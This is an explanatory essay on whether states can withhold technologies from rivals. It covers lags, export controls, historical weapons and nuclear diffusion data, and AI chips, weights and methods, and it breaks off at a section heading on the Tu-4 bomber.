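# Can States Keep a Technology from Their Rivals? Diffusion, Denial and the Incentives to Race

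## What it means for a technology to spread between rivals

In international politics, diffusion is the spread of a technology from the state that first has it to other states. It can happen by any route, including a sale, a copied design, a theft, an engineer who emigrates, or a rival's own research once the rival knows what to look for. Emily Goldman and Leslie Eliason, quoted in E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion*, define diffusion more narrowly as "the introduction, application, and institutionalization of new technologies and practices", so a weapon that sits in a warehouse would not count. For governments, the main questions are whether a state can keep a technology from a rival and what the prospect of its spread leads each side to do.

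The lag is the time between the first state's use of a technology and a given rival's use of it. For the first state, this gap is its lead. A government that wants to protect its lead can try to advance faster, and if the rival does the same, the two are in a race, a contest in which rivals spend money or accept danger in order to have a technology first. It can also turn to denial, which means using measures short of force to withhold the goods, knowledge or services the rival needs. Export controls, the legal rules that forbid or license sales and transfers abroad, are a familiar form of denial. Or it can destroy what the rival is building. A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack the state believes is imminent. Rivals anticipate these measures, and a state that expects to lose access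 to something next year has a reason to buy, copy or steal it this year.

How long a technological lead lasts affects what a country can sensibly do to gain one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes governments that loosen AI safety rules to stay ahead of a foreign competitor. Abiri argues that this policy assumes a burst of speed can produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. If rivals catch up within months, the country has accepted lasting risks for a short advantage. Even a lasting lead would justify the policy only if safety rules slowed developers appreciably and getting there first added more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment took away, and Abiri disputes both conditions.

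A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two friends bet ten dollars on a football match. It is near-zero-sum when the sides share some gains or losses, but these matter little, as when both friends would be sorry to see the match rained off but care far more about the ten dollars. Rivalry over a dangerous technology may fit neither description, since an accident or a war could hurt everyone. Abiri complains that policymakers who talk about AI as a zero-sum contest overlook the dangers both sides share.

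### Knowing, building, fielding and using

Saying that a country "has" a technology could mean that its scientists know it is possible, that they have built a working example, that its armed forces or firms have it in quantity, or that those forces or firms use it well. Years can separate these stages, and some countries stop partway.

The knowledge that a technology is possible is very hard to withhold, because the first public use reveals it. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works, recounts that between those dates scientists recognised that a bomb was possible in theory, and the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. After Hiroshima, no government had to wonder whether a bomb would work. This helps imitators, who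 can skip the leader's mistakes, as Gilli and Gilli (2019) point out in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, and run less risk of spending money on a project that turns out to be technically impossible.

Building a first working example also takes materials, money and skill. For a few technologies, building that first example is the step that matters most. Even a rudimentary nuclear weapon confers enormous power, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. By contrast, a single tank or fighter aircraft changes very little.

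The number of weapons a state holds is harder to track than when it first acquired them. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records whether each state was using each of 29 kinds of arms in a given year, but not how many it held, because sources from before the twentieth century rarely mention quantities. Hariri and Wingender defend this yes-or-no measure by arguing that armies like to standardise and so replace old arms quickly. Russia, for example, adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million of them, enough for every soldier. The argument is fair for rifles but seems weaker for expensive modern equipment, since an air force may fly a few squadrons of the newest aircraft beside a much larger fleet of old ones.

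The same data leave out doctrine and organisation, which affect how well a state can use a technology. According to Horowitz, aircraft carriers spread further than carrier warfare after the Second World War because a navy could acquire the ship without mastering how to fight with it. E-International Relations reports that scholars generally agree that weapons are comparatively easy to acquire and that the doctrines, tactics and organisation around them are the hard part. Gilli and Gilli reject the claim about acquisition. They argue that the most advanced modern weapons have themselves become very hard to copy, and that scholars who think otherwise have drawn their lessons from an age of simpler machines.

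In AI, too, having a technology is different from being able to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot put online in July 2026 for anyone to download. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI's arithmetic. A national laboratory with a data centre could start almost at once, while a small hospital could download the same files and be unable to use them. Any figure for how far one user lags behind another therefore depends on whether the lag is measured to the download, to the first working copy, or to the point when the model is doing useful work. Two careful analysts can publish very different figures for the same pair of countries because they chose different end points.

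### Stopping a rival and slowing it down

Preventing diffusion means ensuring that a rival never gets the technology, while delaying it means that the rival gets it later. Prevention is far harder because the rival needs only one route to work, so the leader has to close every route and keep it closed. For an AI model, Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through middlemen, releases by foreign competitors, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities. Blocking one route delays the rival only until another works, and may not delay it at all if another was already faster.

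The two aims also need different tests. Prevention has failed once the rival has the technology, but delay has failed only if the rival would have had it just as soon without the policy, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. A critic who cites a rival's new weapon as proof that export controls do not work is applying the test for prevention, perhaps to a policy meant only to delay. Supporters of controls can make the opposite mistake by crediting the controls with every year of lag, including years the rival lost through its own bad management.

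Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders an early copy of a model that is good at finding software flaws. In Commey's analysis, they gain a real head start only if they finish putting their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the general release.

It also matters whom the policy is meant to delay, because spread to a rival state differs from spread to everyone. A rival government has laboratories, spies and money that a petty criminal or a volunteer maintaining free software lacks. Withholding a technology delays only those who have no other way to get it. Commey argues that a restriction aimed at a foreign intelligence service may therefore delay that service very little and delay poorly funded defenders much more. The restriction may still be worth having, because it also delays opportunists who would have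 almost no access to the capability until someone released it to the public. Commey does not claim to know which effect is larger, since nobody has yet measured how long each group needs to find a substitute.

Nuclear weapons have spread only between states, whereas an AI model that anyone may download becomes available to rival states and petty criminals at the same time.

### A bomb, a stealth fighter and a computer

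How hard a technology is to copy depends a good deal on the kind of technology. A nuclear bomb is a single weapon with a narrow purpose. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, observe that nuclear fission has fairly few military applications, and that a country can keep a strong arsenal without being strong across the civilian nuclear industry. Horowitz finds that nuclear weapons require a lot of money but relatively little reorganisation of the armed forces. The main difficulties for a state trying to copy the bomb are therefore paying for the programme and obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. That material is a choke point, an input that few suppliers can make and that has no ready substitute, so the states that already have the bomb have a specific material to guard.

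The difficulty in building a stealth fighter is making the parts work together. Gilli and Gilli count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s and 300,000 in one of the 2010s. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the American F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Each added part can interfere with others. Three hundred parts make about 45,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but the designer has to find the pairs in which they do, and in a jet engine an error of a tenth of a millimetre can be enough to cause trouble. A thief who steals every drawing still lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and not from documents. The aircraft also draws on many separate fields. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, published by CSET, a research centre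 at Georgetown University, argues that an analyst has to trace the several streams of science and engineering that fed into stealth to understand why one side got it and the other did not.

A state that wants to copy electricity or computing has no single object to copy. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe adopt the economists' definition, under which such a technology can keep improving for a long time, has many different uses across many industries, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change with it. Screws are everywhere but don't qualify, because they only fasten things. The electric motor is a better example. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with a motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and new factory layouts. For manufacturing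 as a whole, those gains arrived some fifty years after the first industrial dynamos.

Scholars disagree about whether technologies of this kind help the weaker side catch up. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argues that they do, because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are low. Horowitz has described a possible future in which commercial AI narrows the gap between armies in the same way. Ding and Dafoe answer that a military with one dynamo has not meaningfully acquired electricity, because it also needs electricians, suppliers and power stations from the civilian economy. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Their evidence comes mainly from one technology, with the submarine as a comparison, and software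 is far easier to copy than a power station. Still, much of the disagreement is about what counts as having the technology. Possession can spread quickly while the supporting industry and competent use across a whole army develop slowly.

The breadth of AI has also made many researchers wary of the phrase "arms race". Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject it for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a weapon system, but accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could occur within that competition. "Technology race" is the more common term.

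### The parts of an AI system

Engineers make a modern AI model by passing huge quantities of text, images or code through a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until its output improves. They need specialised chips to do the arithmetic, methods for setting up the process, and the experience to notice when it is going wrong. The adjusted numbers are called the model weights, and whoever has them can run the model. Chips, weights, methods and experienced engineers can each cross a border without the others.

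Chips are the most tangible of these. They supply the processing power, usually called compute, needed to train and run a model. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so proposals for controlling AI often start with chips, by analogy with uranium. Hatz notes that the analogy is limited because chips are not radioactive, which would make them harder for inspectors to detect, and because nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a finished model's weights.

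A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard disk. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies. Most of the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models over the internet, so a rival can sometimes use a model without having any of its weights.

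Methods are ideas, and they spread through published papers, conversation and stolen documents. They also change how much a developer can get from its other resources, such as chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of a method that gets more out of each chip. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more performance for the same money. Suppose a developer with a large budget reaches a capability before one with a moderate budget. As methods improve, the second developer reaches it too, but by then the same improvements have carried the first well beyond it. A rival can therefore gain every capability the leader had a year ago while remaining a year behind.

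Skilled people carry knowledge that never gets written down. Contracts and trade-secret law can stop a researcher from handing over particular documents, as Abiri notes, but they do not stop the researcher from taking general expertise to a new job.

What a rival gains depends on whether it obtains the model's weights, the chips, the training methods or the experienced people. A rival that copies the weights and has enough chips can run and modify the current model, but may not be able to train a better one. A state with many chips but few experienced people has the hardware to train new models but is short of the expertise. To keep producing frontier models, a country needs the chips, methods and people together for each new one.

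## How quickly rivals have caught up in the past

The fullest record of how weapons have spread, compiled by Hariri and Wingender, covers 29 kinds used by armies and air forces, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. It includes nearly every state between 1816 and 2023, leaving out only present-day countries with fewer than half a million people. The roughly 500 sources include arms makers' sales registers and intelligence reports on foreign armies. Hariri and Wingender date adoption to the first year a state's forces use a weapon, excluding trials of prototypes.

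### Two centuries of rifles, guns and aircraft

The share of states that have a given weapon usually follows a stretched S-curve over time. A few states adopt the weapon early, most of the others follow within a fairly short period, and some adopt it late or never. The breech-loading rifle followed this pattern. A soldier loads it from the rear, so he can reload lying down and fire three to five times as fast as with a muzzle-loader. Prussia issued one to its troops in 1848, and for years only a few of its allies copied it. Then Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 almost every state had breech-loaders. Other countries took about two decades to catch up, but for most of that time they were not trying. Rivals can take a long time to adopt a weapon because they doubt its value, not only because they are unable to copy it.

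Adoption of artillery, tanks and jet fighters levels off before every state has them, at least within fifty years. Hariri and Wingender attribute this partly to cost. Some small countries have never bought such weapons and rely on allies or on their distance from threats.

The second measure is the lag, the number of years between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given country. In 1898 France adopted a 75-millimetre field gun with a hydraulic mechanism that absorbed the recoil, so the crew no longer had to re-aim before every shot. Hariri and Wingender call this kind of gun recoilless artillery. Germany adopted one in 1904, a lag of six years.

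For the leading military states, which include much of Western Europe, Russia and the United States, the average lag over the two centuries is between five and ten years. The average is that long because no country led throughout. Prussia and then Germany led for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States for most of the twentieth. The average also counts a lag of zero for each weapon a state introduced itself, so when these states were behind, their average lag was longer.

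Hariri and Wingender then estimate which factors are associated with a shorter lag, using a regression that controls for differences between weapons, such as price. States that fought a war during a weapon's first ten years adopted it 4.7 years sooner than other states. States with a neighbour that adopted it in those ten years did so 7.0 years sooner than states without one. These two factors are correlated with each other and with wealth, democracy and material strength (an index of population, industry and military size). When the regression includes all five, war is associated with adopting a weapon 2.8 years sooner, and a neighbour's adoption with 3.9 years sooner.

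A stricter test adds country fixed effects, which compare each country with its own usual speed instead of with other countries. This controls for anything permanent about a country, such as its geography. Countries then adopt 2.5 years sooner in association with war and 3.2 years sooner in association with a neighbour's adoption. The effects of wealth, material strength and democracy become too small to distinguish from zero. Wealth may still matter a great deal, because rich countries mostly stay rich, which leaves little variation within each country from which to estimate its effect.

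Hariri and Wingender conclude that in the short run states adopt new arms mainly because they feel threatened. That is plausible, but the timing is imprecise. A country that adopted a weapon six years before going to war could still count towards the war effect. A government already planning a war might also well buy the newest guns first.

States have reason to hurry. Hariri and Wingender examine 103 interstate wars and find that states that attacked with more advanced arms than their target won 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those with less advanced arms. The gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to 29 when they account for material strength, but remains large.

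Two features of the data limit what we can learn from them about a determined rival. First, they count a purchase as adoption. A country that buys foreign jets is treated the same as one that spent fifteen years learning to build its own, but a state trying to protect its lead will not sell to the rival it fears most. Second, they omit several important kinds of weapons. Hariri and Wingender left out naval weapons because landlocked countries have no use for them, and ballistic missiles because their project began as a study of how governments repress their own people. They also kept to conventional arms, which excludes nuclear weapons. The data are therefore a very good record of what most armies carried, but include few of the weapons over which the superpowers competed hardest.

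### Before the industrial age

For earlier periods, historians can rarely date adoption to the year. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) work in steps of a century. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and recorded which of 46 military characteristics were present in each society that held an area at a century mark. The characteristics, which include types of metal, armour, projectile and fortification, are combined into a score for each society. The sample covers 373 societies over almost 10,000 years, up to the Industrial Revolution. The researchers then tested which facts about one century best predicted the score in the next.

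A society's own earlier score was by far the strongest predictor. World population and closeness to the Silk Routes that linked eastern and western Eurasia also helped. Iron and cavalry together predicted later advances in other weapons, perhaps because a society that faced mounted archers needed better armour and walls. Societies also tended to be better armed if they spoke a language related to that of another well-armed society. Farm yields had a weaker effect, which did not appear in every check.

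A state's population and territory had no detectable effect on its later military technology, and neither did the sophistication of its government, money and record-keeping. Arabia had no large state in the early first millennium, yet around 300 CE its people adopted much of the equipment used elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade connected them to the Persian and Roman empires. A power therefore has little reason to expect a small or loosely governed rival to stay badly armed, at least when a good smith could make the weapons.

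Distance from well-armed societies did not predict change either. Hariri and Wingender found a strong neighbour effect, but they measured something different. Their neighbours are states across a border or a narrow sea that have just acquired a particular weapon. The 35 areas, by contrast, are scattered over the globe, so few border one another, and in a hundred years a weapon can travel a long way down a trade route.

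Some of the other results need careful interpretation. World population is the same for every region in a given century, so it cannot explain why one region was ahead of another, and something else that grew over the millennia might predict the scores just as well. Turchin and colleagues accept that a related variable could turn out to be the real cause. They also do not distinguish between invention, adoption and conquest. For example, a valley may acquire iron swords because its people learned to make them or because it was conquered by people who already had them.

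### When one great power follows another

Averages across many states are a poor guide to two powers watching each other closely, and governments have often misjudged how soon a rival would catch up. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, recounts that American intelligence first expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. They repeated this estimate in a report in August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

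Most of the dates for the well-known contests are on the public record. The dates for China are less exact because its armed forces announce little about when new aircraft enter service.

| Technology | First state | Rival | Lag | What counts as having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 (*Dreadnought*) | Germany, October 1909 (*Nassau*) | 2 years 10 months | The navy commissions the first ship |
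| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 (Yusuf) | 4 years 1 month | First successful test explosion |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | First test of a two-stage design, in which a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months | First successful test flight over intercontinental range |
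| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years | Missile in service whose warheads can each hit a different target |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 (F-117) | China, 2017 (J-20) | About 34 years | Combat aircraft designed to evade radar, in service |
| Armed drone | United States, 2001 | China, by 2014 | At most 13 years | Missile-firing drone in military service |

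Several of these lags depend heavily on the milestone chosen. The American hydrogen device of 1952 was an experiment the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry but that drew only part of its energy from fusion. Counting that bomb as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb cuts the lag to nine months. If the milestone is dropping a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, the Soviet Union came first, with its 1955 test, and the United States followed in May 1956.

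A successful missile test did not quickly lead to a usable force. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States did, but by mid-1961 it had fewer in service. After the flight, an American intelligence estimate had put the Soviet force at up to 500 missiles by that date, but according to Yusuf the real figure was four.

The start date can matter just as much. Hariri and Wingender begin their most modern class of fighter with the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. Measured from the F-22, China's stealth lag is 12 years instead of 34. They date the armed drone to 1995, when the American Predator arrived, but the Predator was a reconnaissance aircraft until the United States fitted it with missiles in 2001. Starting in 1995 instead of 2001 would add six years to China's lag.

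The lags of five years or less all come from contests between industrial powers that were already working on similar technology. German yards had built battleships for many years before the *Dreadnought*, and the American missile programme was well under way when the Soviet missile flew. These short lags mostly reflect two programmes running in parallel, so they are a poor guide to how fast a state can copy something from scratch. The 34-year lag for stealth aircraft overstates the time copying takes, because China in 1983 was a poor country with an outdated air force and spent at least some of those years building up an aircraft industry and deciding to pay for such a plane.

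### The bomb after the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. Nuclear weapons then spread much more slowly than almost anyone expected. By early 1963 Britain and France had also tested bombs, which made four nuclear powers. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

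In 1975 at most seven states had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never announced a test, and India, which had tested what it called a peaceful device the year before. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) now lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown by about one a decade since Kennedy spoke.

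Kennedy's warning drew on a secret memorandum that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a month before. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces its country-by-country table. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had built one by then. India and South Africa did so later, and South Africa eventually dismantled its six weapons. The other four never built any.

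The memorandum was more careful than the speech because McNamara estimated separately how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one. Canada could have tested within a year or two, sooner than any other non-nuclear state on the list except China, but its motivation was "very low". Japan's was also very low, though a Chinese bomb could change that. Kennedy mentioned none of this in public, and Yusuf thinks the omission added to the alarm among outside experts.

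Many of those experts were already treating countries that could build a bomb as though they soon would. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research body, concluded from industrial and technical indicators that 12 countries could each make a few plutonium weapons within five years. Only three of them, China, France and India, have ever done so. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that the number of potential nuclear states could reach 32 by 1995. In 1962, two years before China's nuclear test, he had co-written a much calmer book, which argued that the right incentives could persuade capable states not to build weapons.

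Forecasters sometimes underestimated how quickly a country could build a nuclear weapon. They did so with the Soviet Union, and again with China's production of highly enriched uranium. In 1963 the CIA thought that China could not have enough of it for a bomb before 1966, and that 1968 or 1969 was more likely. China's first bomb, in October 1964, used highly enriched uranium. Yusuf finds that every country that built the bomb had already appeared on at least one forecaster's list of potential nuclear states. But the lists included far too many countries, and their dates were unreliable.

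A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Kennedy was answering a question about a nuclear test ban, and he prefaced his numbers with "unless we are successful". Lavoy describes how worry about the spread of the bomb pushed Kennedy's administration towards the test ban and towards a plan, later dropped, for a shared nuclear force that would satisfy Germany and other allies. Policies like these, or the Non-Proliferation Treaty that followed, may have kept some of the expected states from getting the bomb. Others never wanted it, and a good forecaster could have known that in 1963. The number of nuclear states could still rise. CNAS (2026), a Washington research centre, examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that might seek the bomb next.

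### Later bomb projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that later nuclear weapons projects went more slowly than earlier ones, even though knowledge about how to build a bomb has become easier to find since 1945. He counts 17 projects in which a government firmly decided to build a nuclear explosive. He times each one from that decision until the first successful test, the deployment of an untested weapon, or the point when the government gave up. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began from 1970 on, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, taking about 17 years on average. The outcome of Iran's project, which he dates from 1985, was still undecided then, and Iran is not among the nine nuclear-armed states that Kristensen and Korda list for 2026.

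The fall in the success rate is the firmer of the two findings, because the 17-year average rests on only three projects, which took five years (South Africa), 18 years (Pakistan) and 29 years (North Korea). South Africa was faster than the average for the early projects. Many would count North Korea's weak test of 2006 as a success, which would shorten its project by three years and lower the average by one. Hymans calls data of this kind "hardly unimpeachable", because governments hide their programmes and scholars disagree about which ones were serious, but he reports that other scholars' lists show the same trends.

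In the 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans argues that a lack of money does not explain why the later nuclear projects were slower, since the countries that failed were richer per head, on average, than those that succeeded. He gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty only a small part of the credit for the slowdown, because its inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and the slowdown was visible well before then.

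Hymans's own explanation is management. A bomb project needs thousands of skilled people to do exacting work for years, and they do it badly when political leaders overrule them, set them against one another or promote the loyal over the competent. Leaders can do this more easily where institutions are weak and one man's orders go unchallenged. Most of the later projects began in such states. China in the 1950s was poor and Mao Zedong distrusted experts, but its scientists tested a bomb nine years after the project began, three years ahead of their target. Hymans credits the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, with shielding them from politics. Iraq, by contrast, spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

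These cases fit the argument well, but there are few of them, and an observer who already knows that a project succeeded is more likely to judge its management good. Sagan, another political scientist, writes that researchers in his field often neglect technical facts about the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and process nuclear material, even though these facts strongly affect how fast a state can get a bomb. Hymans does consider some of these facts, pointing out that most of the later projects began in countries that already had a research reactor, which should have made them quicker.

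Hymans's evidence is strongest against confident claims that anyone can now build the bomb. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, wrote in 2009 that a well-industrialised society could have the bomb less than three years after deciding to build it, and gave Brazil as one example. Brazil, which is on Hymans's list, began in 1978 and gave up after 12 years.

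### Cases missing from the record

These figures cover only technologies and programmes that got far enough to leave a record, and they could change if the missing cases were included.

Hariri and Wingender left out some technologies that failed, because they included an improvement to an existing type of weapon only if it was clearly more effective and came into widespread use. Their S-curves therefore had to rise, since a weapon that most armies rejected would not be in the data. Their regression also drops every case in which a state never adopted the weapon, so its lags show how long adopters took but not how likely a rival was to adopt at all. For their map of average lags, they instead assumed a lag of 50 years for each weapon a state had not adopted, which is a reasonable guess.

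Their averages also leave out armed drones and the newest generation of fighters, which are still spreading. Because the averages exclude stealth fighters, which are the best test, they cannot settle whether the most advanced weapons have become much harder to copy, as Gilli and Gilli argue.

A list of catch-up times may leave out contests in which the rival never caught up, because they have no second date to record. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969. The Soviet Union tried, failed and eventually cancelled its programme, and no other country has done it since. In other cases the rival chose not to follow. From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send its warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit and so approach the United States from the south. American planners knew about it, but the United States never deployed one.

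Hymans's record of nuclear weapons projects leaves out countries that only explored the idea, which makes sense for studying how projects fare once a government is committed. But many of the countries best placed to succeed after 1970, including Germany, Japan and Canada, did not try. Those that did try were therefore mostly states with weaker industry or institutions, and their 17-year average probably overstates how long a rich and well-run country would need today. It may also be a poor guide to how long a rival with first-rate laboratories and a large budget would take.

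The early projects' record of seven successes in seven attempts is also somewhat suspect. Hymans's list omits Germany's wartime uranium project, which began in 1939 and never produced a bomb. Leaving it out is defensible, because the German leadership never committed to a full-scale effort, but including it would make the record seven out of eight. Other failures may still be secret. South Africa built its weapons in the 1980s and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them, and a government whose project failed has even less reason to disclose it.

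People also remember past contests selectively. The best-known ones, such as those over dreadnoughts and early hydrogen bombs, are mostly cases in which two wealthy powers spent heavily and finished close together, and they are famous partly because they were close. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American nuclear experts and officials share a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the past and future organised around the spread of the bomb, which shapes what they notice. In that view, the Soviet test of 1949 looks like the start of a pattern, and it is easy to overlook Sweden, which had the means to build a bomb but decided against it.

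## How a rival copies a technology, and where copying fails

A rival can get a technology by buying it, reading about it, hiring people who know it, stealing the documents, taking a captured example apart, or inventing it again. The Soviet Union did all six between the 1930s and the 1950s. None of these routes delivers the whole technology, and how long copying takes depends largely on what the rival has to supply for itself.

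### What each route supplies

A buyer gets a working machine at once. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships were British-made. As Gilli and Gilli describe, Japan bought particular foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and built improved versions, and by the 1920s its yards could make warships as good as any navy's. But the seller decides what to sell and how much to explain. In 2004 China broke an agreement to build Russian Su-27 fighters under licence and set out to make its own version. It already knew how to assemble the aircraft, but at one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, against every 400 for the Russian original.

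Published research gives a copier the principles behind a technology, but not everything needed to build it. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how an object's edges scatter radio waves. Engineers at the American company Lockheed found it in the 1970s and used it to design the F-117 stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union had the theory first but never put a stealth aircraft into service. The theory didn't help with the rest of the aircraft's design, and the F-117's angular shape made it so unstable that it needed software to make constant small corrections in flight. Gilli and Gilli trace that software to more than twenty years of earlier work on computer-assisted flight control.

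A rival can recruit experienced people to gain the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union brought in German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, whose team helped it produce pure uranium metal. But one recruit knows only part of a large project. Lockheed designed the F-117 with about fifty engineers, whereas more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. A single defector could therefore explain much less of the F-35 than of the F-117.

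A spy can supply drawings, measurements and reports of what failed, but the copier still needs the tools to use them. The American naval officer John Walker ran a spy ring that helped the Soviet Union learn how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, in breach of export controls. Gilli and Gilli use the propellers to show the limits of espionage, but the Toshiba purchase suggests that a copier can sometimes buy the tools it lacks.

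Reverse engineering means taking a finished product apart to learn how to make it. Engineers can measure the parts and analyse the materials, but they cannot see why the designers made their choices or how the factory kept its errors small. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 and later displayed what it called a copy. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018), Gilli and Gilli found no evidence that Iran had copied anything beyond the frame, since the model on display did not even have landing gear. Iran did fly a drone that closely resembled the RQ-170 in February 2018, when an Israeli helicopter shot it down.

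A rival that reinvents a technology may start out knowing little more than that it is possible. It has to do all the work itself, but it ends up understanding the result. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is probably an example. The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs attended a 1946 conference on the weapon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but the design discussed there turned out not to work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did in 1951, more than a year after Fuchs confessed, and Soviet physicists reached an equivalent idea in 1954. Some American writers have suggested that the Soviet physicists learned the principle from the fallout of the 1952 American test, but veterans of the Soviet programme denied it.

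### The Soviet atomic bomb

Fuchs had far more to offer on the atomic bomb. He worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1944 with the British team. According to the historian David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, as described by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American bomb showing its components and important dimensions. He also explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until a chain reaction can run through it. This explanation was especially valuable because plutonium from a reactor does not work in the simpler design, in which a gun fires one piece of nuclear material into another. Los Alamos had discovered this only in 1944 and had to reorganise its work around implosion.

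Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, was one of the few people allowed to see the stolen material. He wrote in 1943, before Fuchs reached Los Alamos, that espionage had supplied "very important guidelines". But he and Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, could not rule out that the Americans had planted false information, so Soviet scientists repeated many of the measurements and calculations. The stolen papers showed which approaches were worth trying and gave Kurchatov a way to check his own teams' results.

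The Soviet Union still had to build an industry. It had little uranium in 1945, and Kurchatov reportedly said that about 100 tons of uranium compounds found in Germany saved a year on the first reactor. It also had to open mines, make extremely pure graphite, build a large reactor to produce plutonium, and then build a chemical plant to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. The large reactor's aluminium tubes corroded, and workers had to shut it down in early 1949 for repairs that seriously harmed their health. A 1950 CIA estimate put the whole workforce at several hundred thousand people, most of them in mining.

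Estimates of the time saved vary. According to the Carnegie account, Holloway believes the secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the scientists who passed on secrets together saved about two years. That seems a reasonable upper figure to me, but the Soviet designers also produced a bomb of their own, which provides some independent evidence to compare it with.

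In 1951, Soviet designers tested an atomic bomb of their own design that was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful. They had held their own design back in 1949 because the American one was known to work. If the Soviet Union had relied on its own design from the start, its first test could plausibly have come around 1951, though by then its designers had learned a good deal from the stolen American design.

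Spying could also have saved the Soviet Union less time. The 1949 test had to wait for enough plutonium, and having a bomb design did not speed up the mining of the uranium needed for plutonium. But the intelligence had helped Kurchatov decide to make plutonium in the first place. Any estimate depends on knowing what the spies handed over, and historians are still finding new spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on information about the bomb's design, remained hidden for 70 years.

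### The Tu-4 bomber

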